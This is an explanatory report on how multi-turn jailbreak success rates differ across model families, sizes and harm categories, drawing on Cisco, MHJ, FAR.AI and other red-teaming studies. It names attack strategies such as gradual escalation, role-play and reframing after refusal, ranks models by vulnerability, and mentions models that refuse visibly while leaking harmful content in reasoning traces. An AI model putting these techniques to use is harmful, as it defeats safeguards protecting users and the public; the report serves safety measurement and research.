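# How vulnerability to multi-turn jailbreaks varies across model families, model sizes and harm categories

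## What do single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates measure?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. This later work includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them acceptably. For example, the model learns to decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and to answer a message about self-harm with care. Safety training gives the model a strong tendency to respond this way but leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

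Developers, universities and security companies test how vulnerable models are to jailbreaks by attacking the models themselves, a practice called red teaming. They usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a human or automated judge decided had obtained harmful output. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, so comparing two rates requires knowing how each test worked.

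### How a test is put together

Every test starts from a list of harmful requests. HarmBench, a public benchmark from 2024 that many studies use, contains 510 of them, grouped into harm categories such as cybercrime, misinformation, harassment, and chemical and biological harm. An attacker turns each request into something the model under attack (the target model) might answer. The attacker can be a person, a program or another language model (the attacker model). A judge, which can be a person, a language model or a simpler classifier, then decides whether the target's reply counts as harmful. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores. If the list holds 50 requests and the judge returns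 1 for six of them, the ASR is 12%.

Scripted attacks use messages fixed in advance, while adaptive attacks change with the target's replies and are much harder to withstand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr et al. (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to get past defences that had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Models with safety training tend to refuse to act as attackers, so they need some preparation first. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) retrained 22 models on close to 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. They used one model to grade replies during the attack, so that the attacker could improve its next message, and a separate judge with no part in the attack to score the results afterwards. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025)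 at Cisco instead used a single older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both to write the attacks and to score them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that two judges' scores for the same attack method can differ by tens of percentage points.

A single-turn attack is one message to the model, and the judge looks at the one reply. A multi-turn attack is a conversation of several messages aimed at one harmful result. Single-turn and multi-turn ASR are the success rates of these attacks, but studies differ in what they count for the multi-turn rate. Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the attacker had reached the goal by the end. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study of 15 closed models, counted individual attacks, which averaged about 4.8 per conversation. If one of five attacks in a conversation succeeds,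 the success rate is 100% by conversation and 20% by attack.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. ASR@N is the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, so ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate. Suppose a tester tries each of ten requests five times, and eight of the 50 attempts succeed, spread over five requests. ASR@1 is then 16% and ASR@5 is 50%. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. A whole conversation normally counts as one attempt, however many replies the attacker reads during it.

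Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask what quantity an ASR estimates. They compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial, which interests doctors mainly for what it implies about patients outside the trial. The quantity an ASR estimates depends on what counts as success, what range of requests the test list is meant to represent, and what the attacker is allowed to do and with what resources. If two tests differ in these respects, comparing their ASRs is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. An ASR also doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter harmful output. Conley and Chang, for instance, deliberately chose prompts that were known to work well.

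### Why conversations became a separate test

Until 2024 most evaluations sent one message and read one reply. HarmBench works this way, and several new defences (extra training or internal changes meant to make a model harder to jailbreak) held the success rate of automated attacks on it close to 0%. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), usually known as MHJ after its dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, tested four such defences, all built on the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three experienced human testers from the data company Scale AI had at most 30 minutes each, with no limit on turns. Human reviewers and then a GPT-4o classifier checked the successes. The testers reached a success rate above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated single-turn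 attacks.

Human testers succeeded on 51.7%, 70.4%, 75.4% and 87.9% of requests, depending on the defence. Against the defence where they reached 75.4%, the best of six automated attacks succeeded on 5.8% of requests, and at least one of the six succeeded on 10.0%. The defence with the 70.4% rate had a reported rate of 0% in its developers' own tests, which may have used a different system prompt. The defence with the 87.9% rate was already weak against automated attacks, at least one of which succeeded on 68.3% of requests. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, possibly because the defenders had prepared mainly for single messages.

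The difference should not be attributed entirely to multi-turn conversation, because the testers were also people rather than programs, they had time to think, and a second or third tester could start afresh. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures one-to-one.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine et al., 2024), a controlled comparison of the same attacks in both formats, found a much smaller average effect. Single prompts worked 21.0% of the time and conversations 24.1%. However, the two formats often succeeded with different attacks. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt. Testing in one format can therefore miss attacks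 that work in the other, even when the average success rates are close.

Most later studies fall between these two designs. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, kept the harmful intents the same in both formats and used an automated tool to write the single-turn attacks. Chang and colleagues changed more between formats. Their single-turn test used 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private database, while their multi-turn test used an adaptive attacker that pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies for each. The gap between their single-turn and multi-turn results therefore combines the effects of extra turns, an attacker who can react and a different set of harmful requests. It is still some evidence of how exposed a model is, because real attackers do react, but it is weaker evidence of why a model gives way.

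### Three ways to state the gap

The multi-turn gap is multi-turn ASR minus single-turn ASR for the same model. Stated this way it is a difference in percentage points, which is what "gap" means when no other unit comes with it. Some researchers prefer the ratio, multi-turn ASR divided by single-turn ASR. A third option is the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so that a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 75% chance has odds of 3. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that:

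ln(p/(1 − p))

One subtracts this value for the single-turn rate from the value for the multi-turn rate. Three invented models show how much the choice matters.

| Invented model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6.0 | 1.84 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 40 | 5.0 | 2.20 |
| C | 30% | 75% | 45 | 2.5 | 1.95 |

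For model B, the log-odds of success are ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 for single-turn attacks and ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 for multi-turn attacks, a difference of 2.20. Model C has the widest gap in percentage points, A has the largest ratio, and B has the largest shift in log-odds.

The gap in percentage points is the easiest measure to interpret, since it gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts. But it is capped, so a model that already fails 80% of single-turn tests cannot have a gap above 20 points. The ratio is also capped, at 1.25 for that same model, and it is unreliable for models with very low single-turn rates because it depends on so few successes. Suppose model A's 1% single-turn rate comes from one success in 100 requests. A second success by chance would raise the rate to 2%, which would cut the ratio from 6 to 3 but the gap only from 5 points to 4. Log-odds have no cap,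 which is why Panfilov and colleagues converted their ASRs to logits before fitting straight lines to them. But model A's log-odds difference would also fall, from 1.84 to 1.14, and the measure is undefined when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

The gap can also be negative, and the ratio below 1, when single-turn attacks on a model succeed more often than multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang found three such models.

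Published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates may be in percentage points even when they are labelled with a percent sign. Chang and colleagues give the gap for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as "+73.48%", where the rate rose from 12.70% to 86.18%, or 73.48 percentage points. A 73.48 percent increase would have raised the rate only to about 22%.

### Open-weight models, closed models and finished products

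A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its replies. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machines. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, either a product such as a chat application or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send the model messages directly.

Closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models have to depend mainly on safeguards inside the model (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). Anyone who has the weights can also change them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research has shown that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. Panfilov and colleagues did this to build their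 attackers. Jailbreak tests measure only how an unmodified model responds to messages, so a low ASR for an open-weight model does not show how it would behave after someone modified it.

Most of the published comparisons test bare models, with little or nothing around them. A product adds a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions, placed before the user's conversation) and often filters that screen inputs and outputs. Conley and Chang state that their results do not describe deployed products with these layers. Conditions vary even among bare-model tests. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the safety-minded system prompt of an older model, Llama 2, as a shared baseline, whereas the MHJ testers used a one-line prompt that described the model only as a helpful assistant.

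The MHJ study includes a measure of how one product feature affects attack success. One of the four defences it tested, a closed system called CYGNET, detects harmful content as the model produces it. A detection ends the conversation on CYGNET's chat page, but a user of the API can carry on. The testers used the API and recorded whether each success came before or after a detection. They succeeded on 169 of the 240 requests before any detection, which is the 70.4% in the headline figures. Carrying on after a detection gave them another 17 successes, for a total of 77.5%. For closed models in general, a test through the API probably overstates what a user of the finished product could obtain. This does not apply to an open-weight model run without added filters, because its users interact with the model directly.

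In Cisco's two studies, multi-turn attack success rates range from about 8% to about 93%. That range raises three questions. Which developers' models fail most often in multi-turn attacks, and which of those models looked safe when tested with single messages? Are larger and more capable models harder to jailbreak over several turns than smaller models in the same family? Which types of harmful output, from weapons and cybercrime to hate speech and self-harm, become easier to obtain when an attacker sends several messages instead of one?

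## How do open-weight models compare with one another?

In November 2025 Chang and colleagues ran the same single-turn and multi-turn tests on eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time across the models, while single-turn attacks succeeded at most 22% of the time on any model.

Chang and colleagues tested each model with 1,024 single-turn prompts, balanced across types of harm and attack techniques, including 65 on malicious code. For the multi-turn test, the 96 goals and five strategies make 480 pairings. They report a total of 499 conversations "across all models", averaging 5 to 10 turns. That total could mean 499 for each model, or 499 shared among the eight, about 62 each.

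| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 | 4.2 | 3.82 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 | 5.2 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 | 6.8 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 | 4.4 | 2.88 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 | 8.5 | 2.86 |
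| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 | 6.5 | 2.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 | 6.2 | 2.27 |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 | 1.7 | 0.66 |

The average attack success rate across the eight models is 13.11% for single-turn attacks and 64.21% for multi-turn attacks. No model is close to the multi-turn average, with four above 79% and four below 55%. The gap between the two rates is widest for Qwen3-32B in percentage points, Phi-4 by ratio and Mistral Large-2 in log-odds, and narrowest for Gemma-3-1B on all three measures. The multi-turn rate is 1.7 to 8.5 times the single-turn rate, so the "2× to 10×" increase in Chang and colleagues' abstract is slightly too high at both ends.

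### What a single-turn score predicts

Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b have identical single-turn scores, each failing on about 65 of the 1,024 prompts. In multi-turn conversations, attacks succeeded 54.20% of the time against Phi-4 and 39.66% against GPT-OSS-20b. The attack success rates of Llama 3.3-70B and Gemma-3-1B differ by 1.4 percentage points in single-turn tests and 61 points in multi-turn tests. Qwen3-32B had a lower single-turn rate than Gemma-3-1B but failed more than three times as often in multi-turn conversations.

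Single-turn rates still partly predict how models rank in multi-turn tests. Mistral Large-2 is the most vulnerable model in both tests, and the three models with the lowest single-turn rates are all in the less vulnerable half of the multi-turn ranking. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.62, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without Gemma-3-1B, it rises to about 0.83. A very low single-turn rate was therefore a fair sign that a model would do better than most in multi-turn tests, but a poor guide to how often it would fail in them.

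Part of the trouble is that single-turn rates are so close together. Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3.1 are within 5.4 points of one another, and with 1,024 prompts each, every rate has a margin of error of about two points. Their order could easily change with a new sample of prompts. Developers' own single-message tests have the same weakness. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation of GPT-OSS-20b found refusal rates between 96.0% and 98.2%, which is roughly in line with the model's 6.35% single-turn rate but would not have predicted its 39.66% multi-turn rate.

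### The same models fail under every strategy

Cisco's attacker used five strategies: leaving the purpose of a request ambiguous, escalating gradually (known as Crescendo), splitting a request into parts, adopting a role, and reframing a request after a refusal. The table gives the success rate of each.

| Model | Ambiguity | Escalation | Splitting | Role-play | Reframing | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
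| Mistral Large-2 | 94.78% | 92.69% | 95.00% | 92.44% | 89.15% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 89.27% | 85.28% | 91.33% | 87.37% | 81.82% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.23% | 89.33% | 86.69% | 84.29% | 81.75% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86.91% | 80.19% | 79.66% | 71.48% | 82.37% | 15.4 |
| Phi-4 | 49.13% | 49.21% | 55.63% | 55.52% | 60.71% | 11.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.19% | 50.32% | 47.59% | 46.34% | 49.26% | 4.0 |
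| GPT-OSS-20b | 37.74% | 38.31% | 41.58% | 36.40% | 43.26% | 6.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.55% | 23.90% | 25.51% | 19.80% | 32.56% | 12.8 |

A given model's rate varies by 4 to 15 points across strategies, while the rate for a given strategy varies by 57 to 73 points across models. Averaged over the eight models, the strategies are almost equally effective, from 61.7% for role-play to 65.7% for ambiguity. About 98% of the variance among the 40 rates is between models. A model that is highly vulnerable to one strategy is highly vulnerable to all of them, so the weakness of Mistral Large-2 and Llama 3.3-70B is not specific to role-play or gradual escalation. Conley and Chang later found the same pattern among closed models.

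Reframing after a refusal was the least effective strategy against Mistral Large-2, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, and the most effective against Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-1B. One possible reason is that this strategy can only be used after a refusal, and the first three models seldom refused for long.

Another explanation for the uniformity is that all five columns come from variations on one set-up, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge. Very different attack methods can produce very different rates on the same model. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), five multi-turn methods succeeded on between 22% and 89% of HarmBench requests to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The 79.65% for DeepSeek V3.1 is likewise the rate against one particular attacker.

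### How much weight the figures can bear

Cisco sells AI security products and ran these tests with one of them, AI Validation. Chang and colleagues write in their disclaimer that they intend the findings partly to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". They also warn that the results may contain false positives and negatives, and that a repeat might not give identical results. Cisco stands to benefit from high failure rates but has less obvious reason to favour Microsoft's model over Meta's, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the averages. Outsiders can't fully check the order or the averages, because the single-turn prompts come from a private database.

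The number of observations behind each multi-turn rate is also unclear. Chang and colleagues say that they scored success by conversation, but the published percentages don't fit that. For example, the rate for Llama 3.3-70B under the ambiguity strategy is 89.27%, and no fraction with a denominator below 177 rounds to that figure. Yet 499 conversations per model would leave only about 100 for each strategy, or about 12 if the 499 were shared among eight models. The rates are probably either based on a unit smaller than a conversation, such as the individual attacks that Conley and Chang counted, or weighted averages.

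With about 62 independent conversations per model, the 14.5-point difference between Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b could be chance, but with 499 it could not. The split between the four models above 79% and the four below 55% is more reliable, because any model in the first group differs from any model in the second by at least 25 points, and usually by much more.

Gemma-3-1B's result is the hardest to interpret. The model has one billion parameters, while the next smallest in the study, Phi-4, has 14 billion. It had the lowest failure rate in multi-turn conversations, but single prompts that manipulate the context succeeded against it 33.7% of the time, close to the 35.8% for Mistral Large-2 and far above the 5.1% for GPT-OSS-20b. Gemma-3-1B may be too small to follow a long exchange or to produce anything the judge would count as harmful. Chang and colleagues instead credit Google's emphasis on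 alignment. Without Gemma-3-1B, the lowest multi-turn success rate in the study is 39.66%, and the smallest gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates is 33.3 points.

Cisco similarly attributed the other gaps to how much each developer prioritised safety over capability. Its position has since changed. In a post about its 2026 results, Cisco called multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier" and denied that it was a by-product of how developers align open-weight models.

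Mistral Large-2, Llama 3.3-70B and Phi-4 came out in 2024 and the other five models in 2025. Most of the eight models' developers have since released successors.

### Newer open-weight models

Cisco has continued testing, and in March 2026 it launched the LLM Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of models tested without added guardrails. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that half of each model's score comes from its resistance to single-turn attacks and half from its resistance to multi-turn attacks. A score of 85% or more counts as excellent and anything under 50% as poor. They add that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't switch off, so a few scores may reflect the provider as well as the model.

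Ortiz (2026) reported in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* that two Mistral models, Magistral Small 2509 and Ministral 3 14B, held the last two places when the leaderboard launched. The bottom ten also included models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Cohere and xAI. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek also supplied three of the four most vulnerable models in the November study. The leaderboard combines single-turn and multi-turn results, so a low place doesn't prove a high multi-turn attack success rate, but the overlap suggests that the differences between developers lasted beyond one generation of models.

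The leaderboard has since grown to more than 100 models, about half of them open-weight. Cisco lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and K2.5, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and several Qwen3 models, along with six of the eight models from November. The list omits Gemma-3-1B but includes Google's 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. It also omits several of the strongest recent open-weight releases, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo.

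Papers that introduce new attacks report smaller differences between models. *ICON* (2026), which presents a multi-turn attack, reached a success rate of 96.5% against Meta's Llama 4. An existing attack that it tested for comparison reached 82.0% against DeepSeek V3.2, 86.0% against Llama 4 and 86.5% against Llama 3.1. The strongest method in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* succeeded on 94% of requests against DeepSeek V3, 93% against Qwen 2.5 72B and 89% against DeepSeek R1. Repeated attempts also narrow the differences. With ten tries per request, the attacks in *MultiBreak* succeeded on at least 78% of requests against each of its five target models, whichever of its two judges scored them.

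These papers aim to show that an attack works, so their figures reflect the best result a skilled attacker can get more than a typical one. They still affect how to read the November ranking. The choice of open-weight model made a difference of more than 50 points when the attacker was an old model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but most of the models are within a few points of one another, near the top of the scale, against the best published attacks.

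GPT-OSS-20b is a partial exception. *SEMA* (2026), which trains an attacker model to plan whole conversations, calls it "the securest model in our study". This agrees with its place in Cisco's table, which a different team produced using a different attacker. But the trained attacker succeeded more often against GPT-OSS-20b when given more attempts, so the model's advantage is smaller against someone who keeps trying. Against two other small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same method succeeded more than 90% of the time on HarmBench. The Qwen model has only three billion parameters, so small size alone does not protect a model in conversation.

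There is much less evidence on open-weight models released in 2026. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares three of them, the last from Nvidia. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned the study from Superagent, which first ran public benchmarks with fixed prompts. It then gave an AI agent running on GLM-5.2 about 12 attempts per model in each of several areas. The agent could change its approach after a failure, and its methods included multi-turn jailbreaks. In the table below, fixed-prompt scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and the adaptive columns give confirmed failures out of attempts.

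| Model | Refusing harmful requests, fixed prompts | Resisting jailbreaks, fixed prompts | Harmful requests, adaptive | Jailbreaks, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored almost perfectly on fixed prompts, but under adaptive attack they failed on 11 and 10 of 24 attempts respectively, a difference too small to rank them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest in both tests and failed on 18 of 24 attempts under adaptive attack. This resembles Cisco's result, in that a model with a poor score on fixed prompts also did badly under adaptive attack, but a good score was little evidence that a model would resist it.

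These rates can't be compared directly with Cisco's because the agent chose different attacks for each model, and not all of them were conversations. Superagent also counted a failure when the model refused in its visible answer but included the harmful material in its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This happened with both Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 12 attempts, one more finding changes a rate by about eight percentage points. Ubicloud describes the adaptive results as indicative only.

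The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. Cisco's study similarly found that GLM-4.5-Air, from the same company (formerly Zhipu AI), did far better than the Qwen and DeepSeek models. But CAISI did not test conversational jailbreaks. Its cyber test consisted of 30 single-turn requests, which it sent first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests. It never refused on ten longer tasks that involved developing software exploits step by step, with no openly malicious framing.

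Moonshot's Kimi K3 is similar in this respect. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The testers did not have to overcome a refusal over several turns in either case, so the results show what the safeguards cover but not how well they resist multi-turn attacks.

The newest broad comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), scores 56 models on safety, with the open-weight ones run locally and without safety classifiers. Its composite score rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it isn't a multi-turn success rate. Academic work tests older models. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (October 2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, used two Llama 3 models from 2024 as its open-weight targets. Someone choosing among the latest open-weight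 models therefore has to rely mostly on results for their predecessors, and these tests don't include even those for Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model.

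## How do closed models compare, and are they safer than open-weight ones?

In May 2026 Conley and Chang evaluated 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using the kind of paired test that Cisco had run on open-weight models six months earlier. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. The worst closed models did about as badly as the worst open-weight ones, but ten of the 15 failed less often than Gemma-3-1B, the open-weight model with the lowest multi-turn rate.

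Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Both tests used bare models.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% | 55.3 |
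| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% | 19.5 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 16.20% | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2–3.6% | 13.53% | 10–11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.2–3.6% | 13.36% | 10–11 |
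| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2–3.6% | 12.97% | 9–11 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | under 28% | 12.61% | under 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | under 28% | 12.18% | under 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% | 9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.2 |

The single-turn figure for Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site. For three other Claude models, the table gives the range for the whole Claude family. The limits for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano are inferred from Conley and Chang's list of eight models whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which includes neither model.

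Conley and Chang sort the models into three bands by attack success rate. The high band contains Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro. The middle band contains five models between 23% and 44%, and the low band contains eight between 7.89% and 16.20%, including all five Claude models. The order within the low band means little. If the 466 attacks were independent, a rate of 13% would have a margin of error of about three points. Attacks in the same conversation share a history, so the true margin is wider. Counting each conversation as a single trial would make it nearly seven points, which is more than the whole spread among the Claude models. The 57-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the nearest Claude model is far larger than either margin.

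As in the open-weight study, attack strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. Within each of the five strategies, the most and least vulnerable closed models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Role-play was the most effective strategy against closed models, at 29.89%, though it had been the least effective against open-weight models. Gradual escalation was the least effective against closed models, at 20.04%.

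### Amazon's models fail more often on single messages

Single prompts succeeded against Nova Micro and Nova Lite almost two thirds of the time, far more often than against any other model in either Cisco study. Multi-turn attacks succeeded less than half as often against both models. The later Nova 2 Lite resisted both kinds of attack better than its predecessors and had the lowest multi-turn success rate of all 15 models. Its single-turn rate (34.05%) was almost the same as that of Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (34.15%), but Grok's multi-turn rate was 80 percentage points higher.

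The test must be at least part of the reason Nova models appear safer in longer conversations. An attacker can always open a conversation with a single prompt that works, so a model can't really be less vulnerable over several turns than to one message. Conley and Chang don't explain the result, and they describe their design as comparative rather than causal, but their methods suggest some possible explanations.

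Conley and Chang picked some of the single-turn prompts for their high success rates, whereas the multi-turn attacker adapted its messages as it went. A model that falls for well-known tricks but resists ordinary persuasion would do badly on the single-turn test and well on the multi-turn one.

Whether Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn rate is higher or lower than its single-turn rate could also depend on the unit of counting, since the multi-turn rates here are per attack, not per conversation. If each successful attack on the model came in a different conversation, its 7.89% rate per attack would be about 38% per conversation, slightly above its single-turn rate. If the successes clustered in a few conversations, the rate per conversation would stay close to 8%. The published figures fit either case.

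Filters may also play a part. Amazon serves the Nova models through its own cloud, and the kind of provider filter that Sambamoorthy and colleagues warned about may have stayed on during the tests. A filter that reads the whole exchange could stop a suspicious conversation more easily than a single disguised prompt, but the Cisco results don't show that this happened.

### Switching on reasoning halves Grok's multi-turn rate

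Customers can run Grok 4.1 Fast with or without reasoning, and Cisco ran the same prompts and the same multi-turn test on both settings. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. The multi-turn reduction was also larger in log-odds (2.28 versus 0.50).

This comparison is the closest the study comes to a controlled experiment, because the developer, model and test stay the same. It covers only one model, though, and even with reasoning, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15, at 43.47%. Gemini 3 Pro also reasons before it answers, and multi-turn attacks succeeded against it 73.35% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast's attack success rate depends on the reasoning setting, so any quoted rate needs to specify that setting. Conley and Chang argue that developers should publish the safety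 effects of such settings alongside capability scores.

### One rise measured on three scales

Three of the models in the table show how the choice of scale changes the story about which model suffers most in conversation.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 55.3 | 4.1 | 2.52 |
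| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 21.9 | 9.0 | 2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 9.0 | 5.1 | 1.72 |

Gemini 3 Pro has by far the largest rise in attack success rate when measured in percentage points. The ratio is largest for GPT-5.4 and smallest for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models are practically equal in log-odds, because multi-turn conversation multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 12 for both, from 0.22 to 2.75 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.028 to 0.33 for GPT-5.4. It multiplied the odds for Opus 4.5 by less than six.

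On this reading, GPT-5.4 is much safer than Gemini 3 Pro because it starts from a much lower single-turn failure rate. Its resistance weakens about as quickly under persistent attack. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 fail almost equally often on single messages, with about 44 and 55 failures in 2,006 prompts, and diverge only in multi-turn conversations. Their log-odds shifts differ by about 0.7, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if every attack were an independent trial, but could be chance if the sample size is the number of conversations.

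For a company choosing a model to deploy, the multi-turn attack success rate is much more useful than log-odds, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate is three times GPT-5.4's. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether a developer's models have a particular weakness in long exchanges or a general weakness that conversation amplifies. Judged by log-odds, Google's weakness in this study looks general.

### Later closed models

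Cisco's results predate OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Tests of newer models use other methods, so their rates can't be added to Cisco's table, but they give some evidence of whether the developers still rank in the same order.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four closed models with their developers' safeguards in place. The attacks found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one for either would cost more than $14,000. As in Cisco's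 study, the Anthropic and OpenAI models were more resistant than the xAI and Google models. FAR.AI used its own tooling, deliberately held some attacks back and assumed a low-skill attacker, so the gap between the dollar figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, agreed that the reply was harmful. Across the two attack methods used on all three models, attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 5.76% against the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the newest, Fable 5.1. Most of the gap between the two Fable models came from the simpler method,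 which rewords the request persuasively once, with no feedback from the target. It succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The other method, which searches through many versions of a prompt and keeps the promising ones, succeeded on 5.02% and 8.75%.

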